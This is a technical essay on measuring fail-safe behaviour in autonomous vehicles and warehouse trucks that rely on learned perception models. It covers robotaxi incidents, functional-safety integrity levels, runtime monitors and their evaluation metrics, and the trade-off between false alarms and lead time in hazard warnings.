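Cruise assumed that the safe state after a side collision was a place out of traffic. That is reasonable after a scraped door, when a car that stays in its lane risks a second crash. Cruise explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that pulling over was meant to minimise safety risks "and other disruption". Minimising disruption is also reasonable, but it shouldn't count for anything when there may be a person under the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it didn't even need to pull over, but its software did not accept the spot because a lane edge was wrongly labelled in its map.

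Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. A safeguard that only detects such faults would therefore not have prevented the pull-over. An evaluator could score the incident as a fail-safe success under the draft ISO ratio, because misjudging the impact was a malfunction in the ISO sense and the car then stopped without human help. If the test ended at the first standstill, the car would also get an excellent time of 1.78 seconds.

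The recall covered 950 units of the driving software. According to Cruise, the updated version would have kept the car where it was. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A designer can turn this into a simple rule that after any contact that might involve a person, the car stays put until somebody has looked. This rule is consistent with the ISO/IEC principle that uncertain states are unsafe. The drawback is that cars will sometimes block the road after hitting a traffic cone.

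### The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused trouble by standing still. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs the city's largest robotaxi service, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can go. It then waits for the answer, which normally comes quickly. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

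City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the average was almost two long stoppages per car. The city's transportation authority reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*), but it appears to have counted stoppages as cars.

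People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power failure. These are minimum figures, because San Francisco warned in a filing to the state regulator that its records can't fully show how the cars affected emergency response.

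Waymo had assumed that waiting for a human answer was safe. It introduced these checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. Waiting a few seconds is probably the right choice for a single car at a dark junction, but the power failure led hundreds of cars to ask the same staff for an answer at the same time. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency crews, who then had trouble reaching anyone who could move a car. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That seems fair, though the design also contributed, because it made a safe outcome depend on a quick reply.

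Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark junctions without contacting remote staff. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check that the company once considered necessary. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without it, but the evidence is weaker because Waymo didn't separate the crossings that its staff confirmed from the rest. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote operators it has per car. Without these figures, outsiders can't work out how risky the waiting was, or whether the next outage would go better.

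### Mass stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer told Reuters that at least 100 robotaxis had stopped. Police reported no injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of them.

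One passenger's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of heavy passing traffic, and his 20-minute trip took almost two hours. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that the car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency call system responded. This suggests that it could have stopped somewhere better much earlier.

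The police blamed a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central systems. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a lost connection or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop", and that its designers may not have planned for so many cars using it at once. None of this is confirmed. If Zhu is right, stopping was a reasonable precaution for a single car with a bad connection, but not for a whole fleet that depends on the same one. In late April, Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a report, which Reuters could not verify, that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles.

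After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that the cars without charge blocked traffic. An electric car that waits with its computers running uses up the energy it needs to leave, so waiting may be safe for ten minutes but not for several hours.

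### What a measure has to record

A safe stop therefore depends on where the machine ends up, how it gets there and how long it stays. A simple formula combines them:

$$H = h_m + r_s t_s$$

H is the expected number of injuries from a fallback. The manoeuvre itself contributes $h_m$, and the state it leads to contributes $r_s$ injuries per hour for the $t_s$ hours until someone recovers the machine.

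The truck whose sensors have failed in front of the fire exit can either stay there or creep blindly to a parking bay. Suppose that a serious fire breaks out once in 100,000 hours and that a blocked exit would then lead to ten injuries. Staying would therefore cause 0.0001 expected injuries per hour. Suppose also that creeping to the bay carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone on the way, and that the truck poses no risk once it arrives. The two options are equally bad if the truck would otherwise block the exit for one hour. It should therefore stay if a mechanic can fetch it within ten minutes, but creep to the bay if it would otherwise stand there all night.

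Now suppose that the warehouse has 20 such trucks and the same fault stops all of them. One mechanic needs ten minutes per truck. If each truck takes c minutes to recover and N trucks stop together, their total standing time is

$$T = c\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

which here comes to 2,100 minutes. If the same 20 trucks had broken down on 20 different days, the total would have been 200 minutes. If the truck at the fire exit is seventh in the queue, it stands there for 70 minutes, and it should have crept to the bay after all. The right fallback for a truck can therefore change because of what happens to other trucks. Unfortunately, if the fault is in the radio network, the truck has no way of finding out that the others have stopped.

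The injury rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but an evaluator can record most of the calculation's inputs without knowing them. For each test, the evaluator should record the state the machine reached, including its position and who or what was nearby. They should also record the time from the failure until the machine reached that state *and stayed in it*. For the Cruise car, that was 8.8 seconds after the impact, not 1.78. Finally, they should describe the remaining risk and how long it lasted, because "stopped" can describe both a car that waits three seconds at a dark junction and one that waits forty minutes in front of an ambulance.

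To measure the effect on others, testers have to cut the radio link to the whole fleet at once, at least in simulation, and record how many trucks stop, how many exits and aisles they block, and how long the last one waits for a mechanic. Unplugging one truck's camera 200 times in a laboratory would not reveal a queue for the mechanic, because only one truck fails at a time.

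## How is fail-safe behaviour measured when a learned model fails?

Engineers calculated how safely machines fail long before machine learning. Their discipline, functional safety, covers the electronic systems that bring a machine into a safe state or keep it there, such as the circuit that brakes the warehouse truck. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, works well for parts that wear out or break. But when the truck's person detector misses a kneeling worker, usually no part has done either, so only some of the usual metrics apply.

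### Failure rates and integrity levels

In functional safety, a demand is an event that a safety function has to respond to, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't. If the truck's stopping circuit has a probability of 0.002, it fails on one demand in 500. For functions that face a demand more than once a year, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. IEC 61508 groups values of both measures into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

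| Level | Probability of failure on demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The truck belongs in the last column, because the sun alone blinds its camera on 200 mornings a year.

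To estimate these figures, engineers work out how often each part fails and in what way. Safe failures ($\lambda_S$) endanger nobody, for example a loose wire that makes the brakes close. Dangerous failures either show up in the part's self-tests ($\lambda_{DD}$) or stay hidden ($\lambda_{DU}$). Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect. The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected:

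$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}} \qquad SFF = \frac{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

Suppose the braking circuit fails 10 times per million hours. Five of these failures are safe, 4.5 are dangerous but detected, and 0.5 are dangerous and hidden. The diagnostic coverage is then 4.5/5 = 0.90 and the safe failure fraction is 9.5/10 = 0.95. If every detected failure stops the truck at once, only the hidden ones remain dangerous. Their rate is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range.

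If a system rarely faces a demand, mechanics have to find its hidden failures through periodic tests. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, lists the formulas for several designs. For a single circuit with quick repairs, the formula reduces to roughly

$$PFD \approx \lambda_{DU}\,\frac{T}{2}$$

where T is the time between tests, because a hidden failure has on average existed for half that time when a mechanic finds it. With one test a year (8,760 hours), the braking circuit would have a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0022.

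The safe failure fraction can limit the SIL claimed for a device. The limits are stricter for complex devices, such as microprocessors, than for simple ones with well-defined failure modes, according to a poster on the rules from the manufacturer PR electronics. The fraction has a similar flaw to the draft ISO fail-safe ratio, because a part's score can rise when it fails more often. If the braking circuit had 10 more safe failures per million hours, its safe failure fraction would rise from 0.95 to 0.975, although it would be just as dangerous.

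### Detecting, reacting and braking

A self-test that runs once a minute may have excellent diagnostic coverage, but it is useless against a failure that will hurt someone in six seconds. Detection and reaction have to fit within the time to harm, with enough time left for the machine to stop. For a vehicle, it is easiest to check this as a distance:

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here v is the speed, $t_r$ is the time for detection and reaction, and a is the braking deceleration. An empty truck travelling at 2 m/s stops within one metre of applying its brakes. With a tall load, it has to brake half as hard, at 1 m/s², so that the load doesn't topple forwards. At the same speed, the loaded truck covers 1 metre during the half second in which the monitor detects the problem and applies the brakes, and another 2 metres while braking. It therefore stops after 3 metres, 9 metres short of the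 worker kneeling 12 metres ahead. If someone steps out 2.5 metres ahead, the truck hits them at 1 m/s, even if every component works correctly.

| Loaded truck | Detecting and reacting | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, 0.5 s to react, brakes at 1 m/s² | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |
| Takes 1 s to react | 2 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| Brakes at 0.5 m/s² on a wet floor | 1 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| Drives at 4 m/s | 2 m | 8 m | 10 m |

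The same rule in seconds is

$$t_r \le t_{harm} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

For the loaded truck, v/2a is one second, so the monitor has 5 seconds to detect the problem and apply the brakes when the worker is 6 seconds away, and half a second when a person is 3 metres away.

All of this applies equally to a truck with a learned detector, because the stopping distance doesn't depend on why the truck has to stop. The difficulty is assuming that something will trigger the stop.

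### Wrong answers from working parts

A self-test can find a dead pixel or corrupted memory, but "no person ahead" is a valid output even when the detector has missed a worker. The miss therefore produces no error signal to count towards diagnostic coverage.

A learned model's failure rate is also hard to transfer from one site to another. An engineer can measure how often a relay sticks and expect a similar figure in the next warehouse, but a detector's error rate depends on what is in front of the camera. If the company moves the truck from a windowless hall to one with an east-facing loading door, the error rate can change even though the truck is the same.

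Errors also come in clusters. Suppose the detector misses a worker in one image out of ten. If its errors were independent, it would miss the same worker ten times in a row only once in ten billion approaches. But if it misses the worker because of glare, it will probably miss them in the next nine images too, and so will every other truck with the same software. Adding images or trucks therefore gives much less protection than it would if errors were independent.

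A miss rate that is respectable for a vision model can also be far too high for a SIL. If ten people an hour get in the truck's way and the detector completely misses one in a thousand, that is 0.01 dangerous failures per hour, or 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 2. Even one miss in a million would only just reach SIL 1.

### How the standards adapt functional safety to AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is the main attempt to bring AI into this framework. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted it unchanged. The technical report classifies each use of AI by its influence on safety. Level A1 covers AI that can make automatic decisions within a safety function, such as the truck's detector if it triggers the brakes. A learned program that only checks the camera for faults would be at level A2. Level B covers AI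 that engineers use only during development. A route planner that keeps the truck out of crowded aisles would be at level C, because it isn't part of the safety function but affects how often the truck has to brake. At level D, the AI has no influence on safety.

ISO/IEC also sort the technology itself into classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody knows of sufficient methods for class III. Deep learning models are likely to be in class II or III. If the truck's detector were class III, ISO/IEC would offer no suitable set of methods for any use except level D.

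*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, criticises this scheme for ignoring the actual risk from the whole system. The criticism has merit, because a buyer can't judge from the classification alone how dangerous a system is. A model that brakes a soft-nosed cart at walking pace gets the same classification as one that brakes a ten-tonne forklift. ISO/IEC do take risk into account in the requirements for each level, which assessors are to derive from existing risk-reduction methods that start from the risk.

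TR 5469 describes options but sets no requirements. A planned series of technical specifications, TS 22440, will set them. The first part contains requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI describes the series as a guide for professionals who develop safety-related systems. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

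People still disagree about how strictly to regulate systems that reduce risk by less than SIL 1 requires. In the mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, reports that some people would rather not regulate these too strongly. He is less relaxed about developers who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and would ask even them for managed requirements and solid proof that the concept works. This seems right for the truck, since a detector too weak to claim SIL 1 could still be a kneeling worker's only protection.

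For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or PAS 8800, covers the usual hardware and design errors and also "output insufficiencies", roughly outputs that aren't good enough even though nothing has broken. The older figures lack this category. ISO's final draft includes clauses on limiting such outputs, on setting metrics and thresholds for them, and on the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments in the safety case. In February 2026, 14 months after publication, ISO marked the document for revision.

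### Handing over to a simpler controller

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will recognise every person. The usual remedy is to let it do the driving but surround it with components that engineers can verify. In this arrangement, which engineers call the Simplex architecture or runtime assurance, a runtime monitor checks the learned software and hands control to a much simpler controller when necessary. On the truck, it could work like this:

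1. Ten times a second, the learned software proposes a path and a speed.
2. The monitor checks the camera image, the detector's output and how much floor ahead is definitely clear.
3. It calculates whether the truck could still stop on that floor if the learned software kept control for one more cycle. A cycle of 0.1 seconds adds 0.2 metres at 2 m/s, so the loaded truck needs 3.2 metres.
4. If there is less, or if another check fails, the simple controller takes over and brakes along the current path.
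5. The learned software regains control only after a set period without problems, or after a person has checked the truck. Otherwise the truck might jerk back and forth between the two controllers.

The calculation in step 3 is crucial because even a perfectly verified brake controller can't brake in time if it takes over when the worker is 2 metres away. TR 5469 likewise says that in moving systems the monitor has to switch while the system can still reach a safe state.

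The simple controller need not stop the truck every time. Suppose that dust cuts the floor the monitor can check to 2 metres. Solving the stopping formula for speed gives

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx 1.56 \text{ m/s}$$

so the truck could continue at about three quarters of its normal speed wherever that is safer than stopping.

In a related design, sometimes called a safety cage, the learned software stays in control but a simple program limits its commands, for example by capping the speed near obstacles. ISO/IEC warn that simple limits can be so tight that the learned component just mimics the limiter. If the truck has to stop for any object within 3.2 metres, it will stop for pallets as well as people, so the person detector makes no difference.

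### What a monitor can check

Many monitors use the model's own confidence. A detector usually attaches a score to each person it finds, and the truck could slow down when the scores are low. This takes little extra computation, but TR 5469 points out that classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". Confidence scores help even less when the detector misses a person, because it scores only what it finds. Engineers can get a broader estimate of uncertainty by running several models and comparing their answers, although models trained on the same pictures may make the same mistake.

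Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs. In a study of aircraft landings, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in every training image. The monitor rejects a new image if any of these values is extreme compared with the training set. This check could well catch the glare in the warehouse, but it would miss a worker in an unusual posture under normal lighting, because such an image has ordinary brightness and plenty of edges.

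A third approach relies on physical or logical rules. For example, a person can't be five metres tall or disappear between two images a tenth of a second apart, and the truck can't be in an aisle that its wheel sensors show it hasn't reached. Engineers can write down and verify such rules, which is much harder with a learned monitor. But a rule against disappearing people works only if the detector found the person at least once, so it doesn't help if the worker was in the glare from the start.

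Monitors also take time to respond, because a single odd image may mean nothing and designers often make the monitor wait for several in a row. At ten images per second, waiting for five takes half a second, during which the truck travels another metre.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that brakes at every shadow could be very safe and completely useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that expose this trade-off. They compare a system that uses the model alone (f), the same system with a monitor (f, m) and an imaginary system with a perfect model (f\*). Each gets a safety score S and a mission score M for what happens after each prediction. Averaged over all situations, the measures are:

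$$\text{Safety gain} = E\bigl[S_{(f,m)} - S_f\bigr]$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = E\bigl[S_{f^*} - S_{(f,m)}\bigr]$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = E\bigl[M_f - M_{(f,m)}\bigr]$$

Safety gain is how much of the model's hazard the monitor removes, and residual hazard is how much remains. Availability cost is the useful work that the system loses.

Testers often simplify the scores to 0 and 1, so each measure becomes a share of test cases. Suppose the truck's detector is wrong in 50 of 1,000 scenes. The monitor rejects 40 of those 50 scenes, and also 95 of the 950 in which the detector is right.

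| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 40/1,000 | 0.040 |
| Residual hazard | 10/1,000 | 0.010 |
| Availability cost | 95/1,000 | 0.095 |

A truck that brakes in every scene would have a safety gain of 0.050 and no residual hazard, but an availability cost of 0.950. These measures improve on the draft ISO ratio, which ignores unnecessary stops.

The truck's monitor rejects 135 scenes, or 13.5% of them, and catches 80% of the errors. A monitor that rejected the same number of scenes at random would catch 13.5% of the errors on average, so the truck's monitor catches about six times as many. Some published monitors compare much less favourably with random rejection.

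### How monitors perform in tests

Dario and colleagues tested theirs on a runway detector, which finds the runway in pictures from an approaching aircraft. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, marked something else as a runway or placed its box too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20% of the images.

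One monitor checked operating conditions, such as whether the aircraft was within the permitted approach path. The second was the check for unfamiliar images, and the third compared the model's internal values with those from correct detections. Dario and colleagues also retested the second and third monitors on images with added blur, fog, noise and other defects. The percentages below are derived from their results.

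| Images | Monitor | Detector wrong | Errors caught | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Operating conditions | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Original | Unfamiliar images | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Original | Inside the model | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Original | All three | 20% | 48% | 41% |
| Medium frosted blur | Unfamiliar images and inside the model | 39% | 29% | 33% |
| Heavy noise | Inside the model | 82% | 6% | 13% |
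| Heavy noise | Unfamiliar images | 82% | 100% | 100% |

For a random monitor, the last two columns would be equal. On the original images, the checks for operating conditions and unfamiliar images hardly do better than a random monitor. Only the monitor inside the model is clearly useful, catching about twice as many errors as chance would predict. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain nearly matches the sum of the individual gains. This is weak evidence, because the gains from three random monitors would add up in much the same way. It can still make sense to reject an image from outside the permitted approach path, since nobody has shown that the detector works there, but the test doesn't show that it works any worse there.

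The results under heavy noise are more worrying. The monitor inside the model misses 94% of the errors and rejects 46% of the images that the detector got right, which is worse than chance. This is probably because it examines the internal values for each runway the detector has found, so it has nothing to examine if the noise makes the detector find none. A similar monitor on the truck could be good at flagging uncertain detections of people but useless when the detector misses someone completely, which is the error that matters most. The check for unfamiliar images catches every error under heavy noise, but only by rejecting every image. That may be acceptable on an aircraft if a pilot can take over and such noise is rare. Dario and colleagues consider the present loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

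These monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones may exist. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures to benchmark a learned monitor built from fuzzy rules. Such rules allow degrees, such as "rather dark", instead of a yes or no. Shared measures make it easier to compare monitor designs, although the results depend on the detector and the images. Guerin and colleagues say that a monitor that works well with one model may not work with another.

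Results can also change when testers look at the whole machine. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector on a city street where a person steps out between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image defects, from smoke to missing pixels. A monitor checked the contrast and looked for implausible jumps between images, and stopped the car if either check failed.

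| How they scored the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Both rows describe the same monitor in the same simulations. The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little downside when it is scored image by image, but it prevents only half of the accidents and cuts driving time by 80% when it is scored by what happens to the pedestrian.

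The second row is more relevant to safety, but its exact figures call for some caution. Accidents occurred in 15% of the 53 runs, or about eight, so the monitor prevented about four. The car also never started again after a stop, so one mistaken stop early in a run kept it stationary until the end. But the simulation favoured the monitor by letting the car stop instantly from one image to the next. A real car would need braking distance, so the monitor would probably prevent fewer accidents.

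Stopping or rejecting can make things worse. In another test, Guerin and colleagues looked at a drone that must choose an emergency landing site from camera images, with a monitor that can reject dangerous sites. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured as a detector of bad sites, but only about a third when they compared the sites where the drone would actually land. If the monitor wrongly rejects a good site and the drone has no other, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

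*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, therefore recommends evaluating monitors within the system they belong to. Simulation is convenient because testers can replay the same scenario with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevents and the needless stops it causes. For the truck, they would have to include the speed, the load and the half second before the brakes respond.

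### Shared blind spots

A monitor can have the same blind spots as the model it checks. If a truck's model and monitor have both learned from daylight pictures of standing people, both may miss a worker kneeling in the glare. The monitor then provides no protection when the model fails.

Guerin and colleagues' results offer some support for this. They trained a small neural network to sort everyday pictures into ten categories, then tested it on a set that included pictures with altered brightness. It was wrong on about 32% of them. A monitor based on the network's own internal features rejected 23% of the pictures and caught 23% of the errors, which is what rejecting the same number at random would achieve. Another monitor used features from a separate network, trained to reconstruct the pictures instead of sorting them. It rejected 49% of the pictures and caught 57% of the errors. Independence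 seems to have helped a little, though both networks had learned from the same pictures.

Conventional functional safety has a way to account for shared failures. The formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* include a factor β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause and disable both channels of a redundant system together. For two identical circuits, either of which can stop the truck, the probability that both fail is roughly

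$$PFD \approx \frac{\bigl((1-\beta)\,\lambda_{DU}\,T\bigr)^2}{3} + \beta\,\lambda_{DU}\,\frac{T}{2}$$

The braking circuit described earlier, if tested once a year, fails on about 1 demand in 460. Two fully independent circuits would both fail on about 1 in 156,000, but if only 10% of failures have a common cause, this rises to about 1 in 4,500. The second circuit then makes braking failure about ten times less likely, instead of 340 times. For a camera model and a monitor that uses the same image, the share of failures with a common cause (β) could be much higher than 10%, and it would change with the weather.

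The best solution is to give the monitor a different sensor. A laser scanner near the floor measures distance with its own light, so an overexposed camera image doesn't affect it. It would probably detect the kneeling worker's legs even if the detector had never learned to recognise a kneeling person. TR 5469 lists diverse sensing among the ways to avoid shared failures, along with different teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware. If engineers use two neural networks instead, ISO/IEC expect them to show through testing and simulation that the networks don't fail from a common cause.

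Different sensors still share some weaknesses. Thick dust can affect both a camera and a laser, and a scanner near the floor won't detect a worker's arm reaching out from a shelf. The sensors may also feed the same software. In the Cruise collision, the software misjudged data from both the lidars and a side camera. The wheel-speed mismatch that stopped the car was an independent physical signal, but it came late.

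Testers can measure how often both sensors miss the same person. Suppose the camera system misses the person in 50 of 1,000 scenes and the scanner does so in 20. If the misses were independent, both would miss the person in about one scene. If the testers find ten such scenes, the combined system misses the person ten times as often as independence would predict. They should then examine those ten scenes, because a single cause, such as dust, may explain most of them. The scanner also reduces the truck's availability, since it can't distinguish a worker from a pallet and may stop the truck for both.

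One count can combine all these parts. In the 1,000 scenes from before, the detector was wrong 50 times and the monitor caught 40 of the errors. Suppose the truck still had its 3 metres in 38 of those 40 scenes, and that the brakes fail on one demand in 500.

| What goes wrong | Expected unsafe outcomes in 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|
| The monitor misses the detector's error | 10 |
| The monitor reacts too late | 2 |
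| The brakes fail | 0.08 |
| Total | 12.08 |

The braking circuit qualifies as SIL 2, and upgrading it to SIL 3 would prevent few of the unsafe outcomes, because even perfect brakes would prevent less than 1% of them. A monitor that caught five more errors in time would prevent about 40%.

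## When is a hazard warning good enough to act on?

If the warehouse doesn't let the monitor apply the truck's brakes, the monitor can only warn somebody, who must then decide whether to believe the warning. The draft ISO ratio measures the share of hazards that get a timely warning, but a supervisor also needs to know what share of warnings correspond to real hazards.

Suppose one supervisor watches 20 trucks. Engineers divide each truck's working time into one-minute periods, and a hazard that calls for a warning arises in 1 period out of 1,000. The monitor warns in 95% of the periods with a hazard and in 2% of those without one. In 100,000 periods, this gives:

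| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No warning | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures except lead time follow from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazards caught | 95/100 | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 1,998/99,900 | 2% |
| Positive predictive value (share of warnings that are real) | 95/2,093 | 4.5% |
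| Negative predictive value (share of silent periods that are hazard-free) | 97,902/97,907 | 99.995% |
| Warnings per supervisor per hour | 20 × 60 × 2,093/100,000 | 25 |

Some people use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of warnings that are false, which here is 95.5%. If a seller and a buyer define the term differently, the seller may promise a rate of 2% and the buyer may complain of 95% for the same monitor.

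### Rare hazards and false alarms

The monitor is right in 98% of all periods, but wrong in 95% of its warnings. This happens because hazard-free periods outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If p is the share of periods with a hazard, s the share of hazards caught and f the false alarm rate, then

$$PPV = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

For half of the warnings to be real, f has to fall by a factor of 21, to 0.00095, or about one false alarm in 1,050 hazard-free periods. As a rule of thumb, the false alarm rate for a rare hazard must be no higher than the rate of the hazard.

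This is hard to work out from percentages, even for professionals. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes an experiment in which 48 physicians had to calculate how likely a positive test result was to be correct. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts like those in the first table.

Assessors can easily miss this problem in a test. If half of the test scenarios contain a hazard, 98% of the same monitor's warnings will be real. Assessors should therefore recalculate the positive predictive value using the actual warehouse's hazard rate.

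One remedy is to give warnings only where hazards are common. In aisles where people are picking goods, there might be a hazard in 1 period out of 50, and 49% of the monitor's warnings there would be real. But a worker who kneels in a supposedly empty aisle would get no warning.

### Moving the threshold

Many monitors calculate a risk score and warn when it passes a threshold. Designers tend to set the threshold low so that the monitor misses as few hazards as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "fail-safe approach". The name is confusing because the approach does not involve reaching a safe state.

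The next table shows how the truck's monitor would perform at other thresholds. It assumes that the scores for periods with and without a hazard follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Hazards caught | False alarm rate | Warnings that are real | Warnings per hour (20 trucks) | Missed hazards per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 98.6% | 6.7% | 1.5% | 81 | 2 |
| Present | 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 25 | 6 |
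| Higher | 88% | 0.6% | 12% | 8.5 | 14 |
| Highest | 69% | 0.07% | 50% | 1.7 | 37 |

Raising the threshold until half of the warnings are real makes the monitor miss almost a third of the hazards. The monitor would have to distinguish hazards from harmless scenes better, for instance with a second sensor, to catch 95% of hazards with half of its warnings real.

In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) measured this trade-off in a system that uses 56 microphones on a car's roof to detect vehicles hidden behind buildings. They tested it on 42 recordings with an approaching vehicle and 41 without, all made from a stationary car at blind junctions.

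| Setting | Vehicles detected before they came into view | Mean lead time | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in at most 2% of hazard-free sound windows | 88% | 1.69 s | 107 |
| At most 5% | 93% | 2.15 s | 262 |
| Earlier detector, for comparison | 100% | 2.29 s | 350 |

The 5% setting detects two more of the 42 vehicles and adds almost half a second, but more than doubles the false alarms. Even the 2% setting produces 107 false alarms an hour because the system makes a new judgement ten times a second. This hourly figure is rough, since it comes from 11 false alarms in six minutes of recordings. If ten hidden vehicles an hour approached the junction, only about 8% of the warnings at the 2% setting would be real. When the car was moving, its own noise interfered, and the 2% setting detected only 29% of the vehicles.

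Early warnings are also less reliable than late ones. Xu and Sankar's system scores a sound window with an approaching vehicle higher than one without 70% of the time, and 92% of the time in the last second before the vehicle comes into view. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* adds that a very early warning leaves time for the threat to disappear. If the kneeling worker gets up and leaves, the supervisor will probably remember the warning as a false alarm, even though the hazard was real.

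### How much lead time is enough

The required lead time depends on what the receiver has to do. For someone who has to stop the truck, it is

$$L = t_p + t_c + \frac{v}{2a}$$

where $t_p$ is the time the person needs to notice the warning, understand it and respond, $t_c$ is the time the command takes to reach the brakes, and v/2a allows for braking. If the supervisor needs 4 seconds and the radio half a second, an empty truck at 2 m/s requires a lead time of 5 seconds. A loaded one, which brakes half as hard, requires 5.5 seconds. In the glare incident the warning came 5.5 seconds before the collision, so with a loaded truck there would be no time to spare. A brake controller that reacts in a tenth of a second could manage with 0.6 seconds for the empty truck. The worker doesn't have to stop the truck at all, but might need 3 seconds to get up and step aside.

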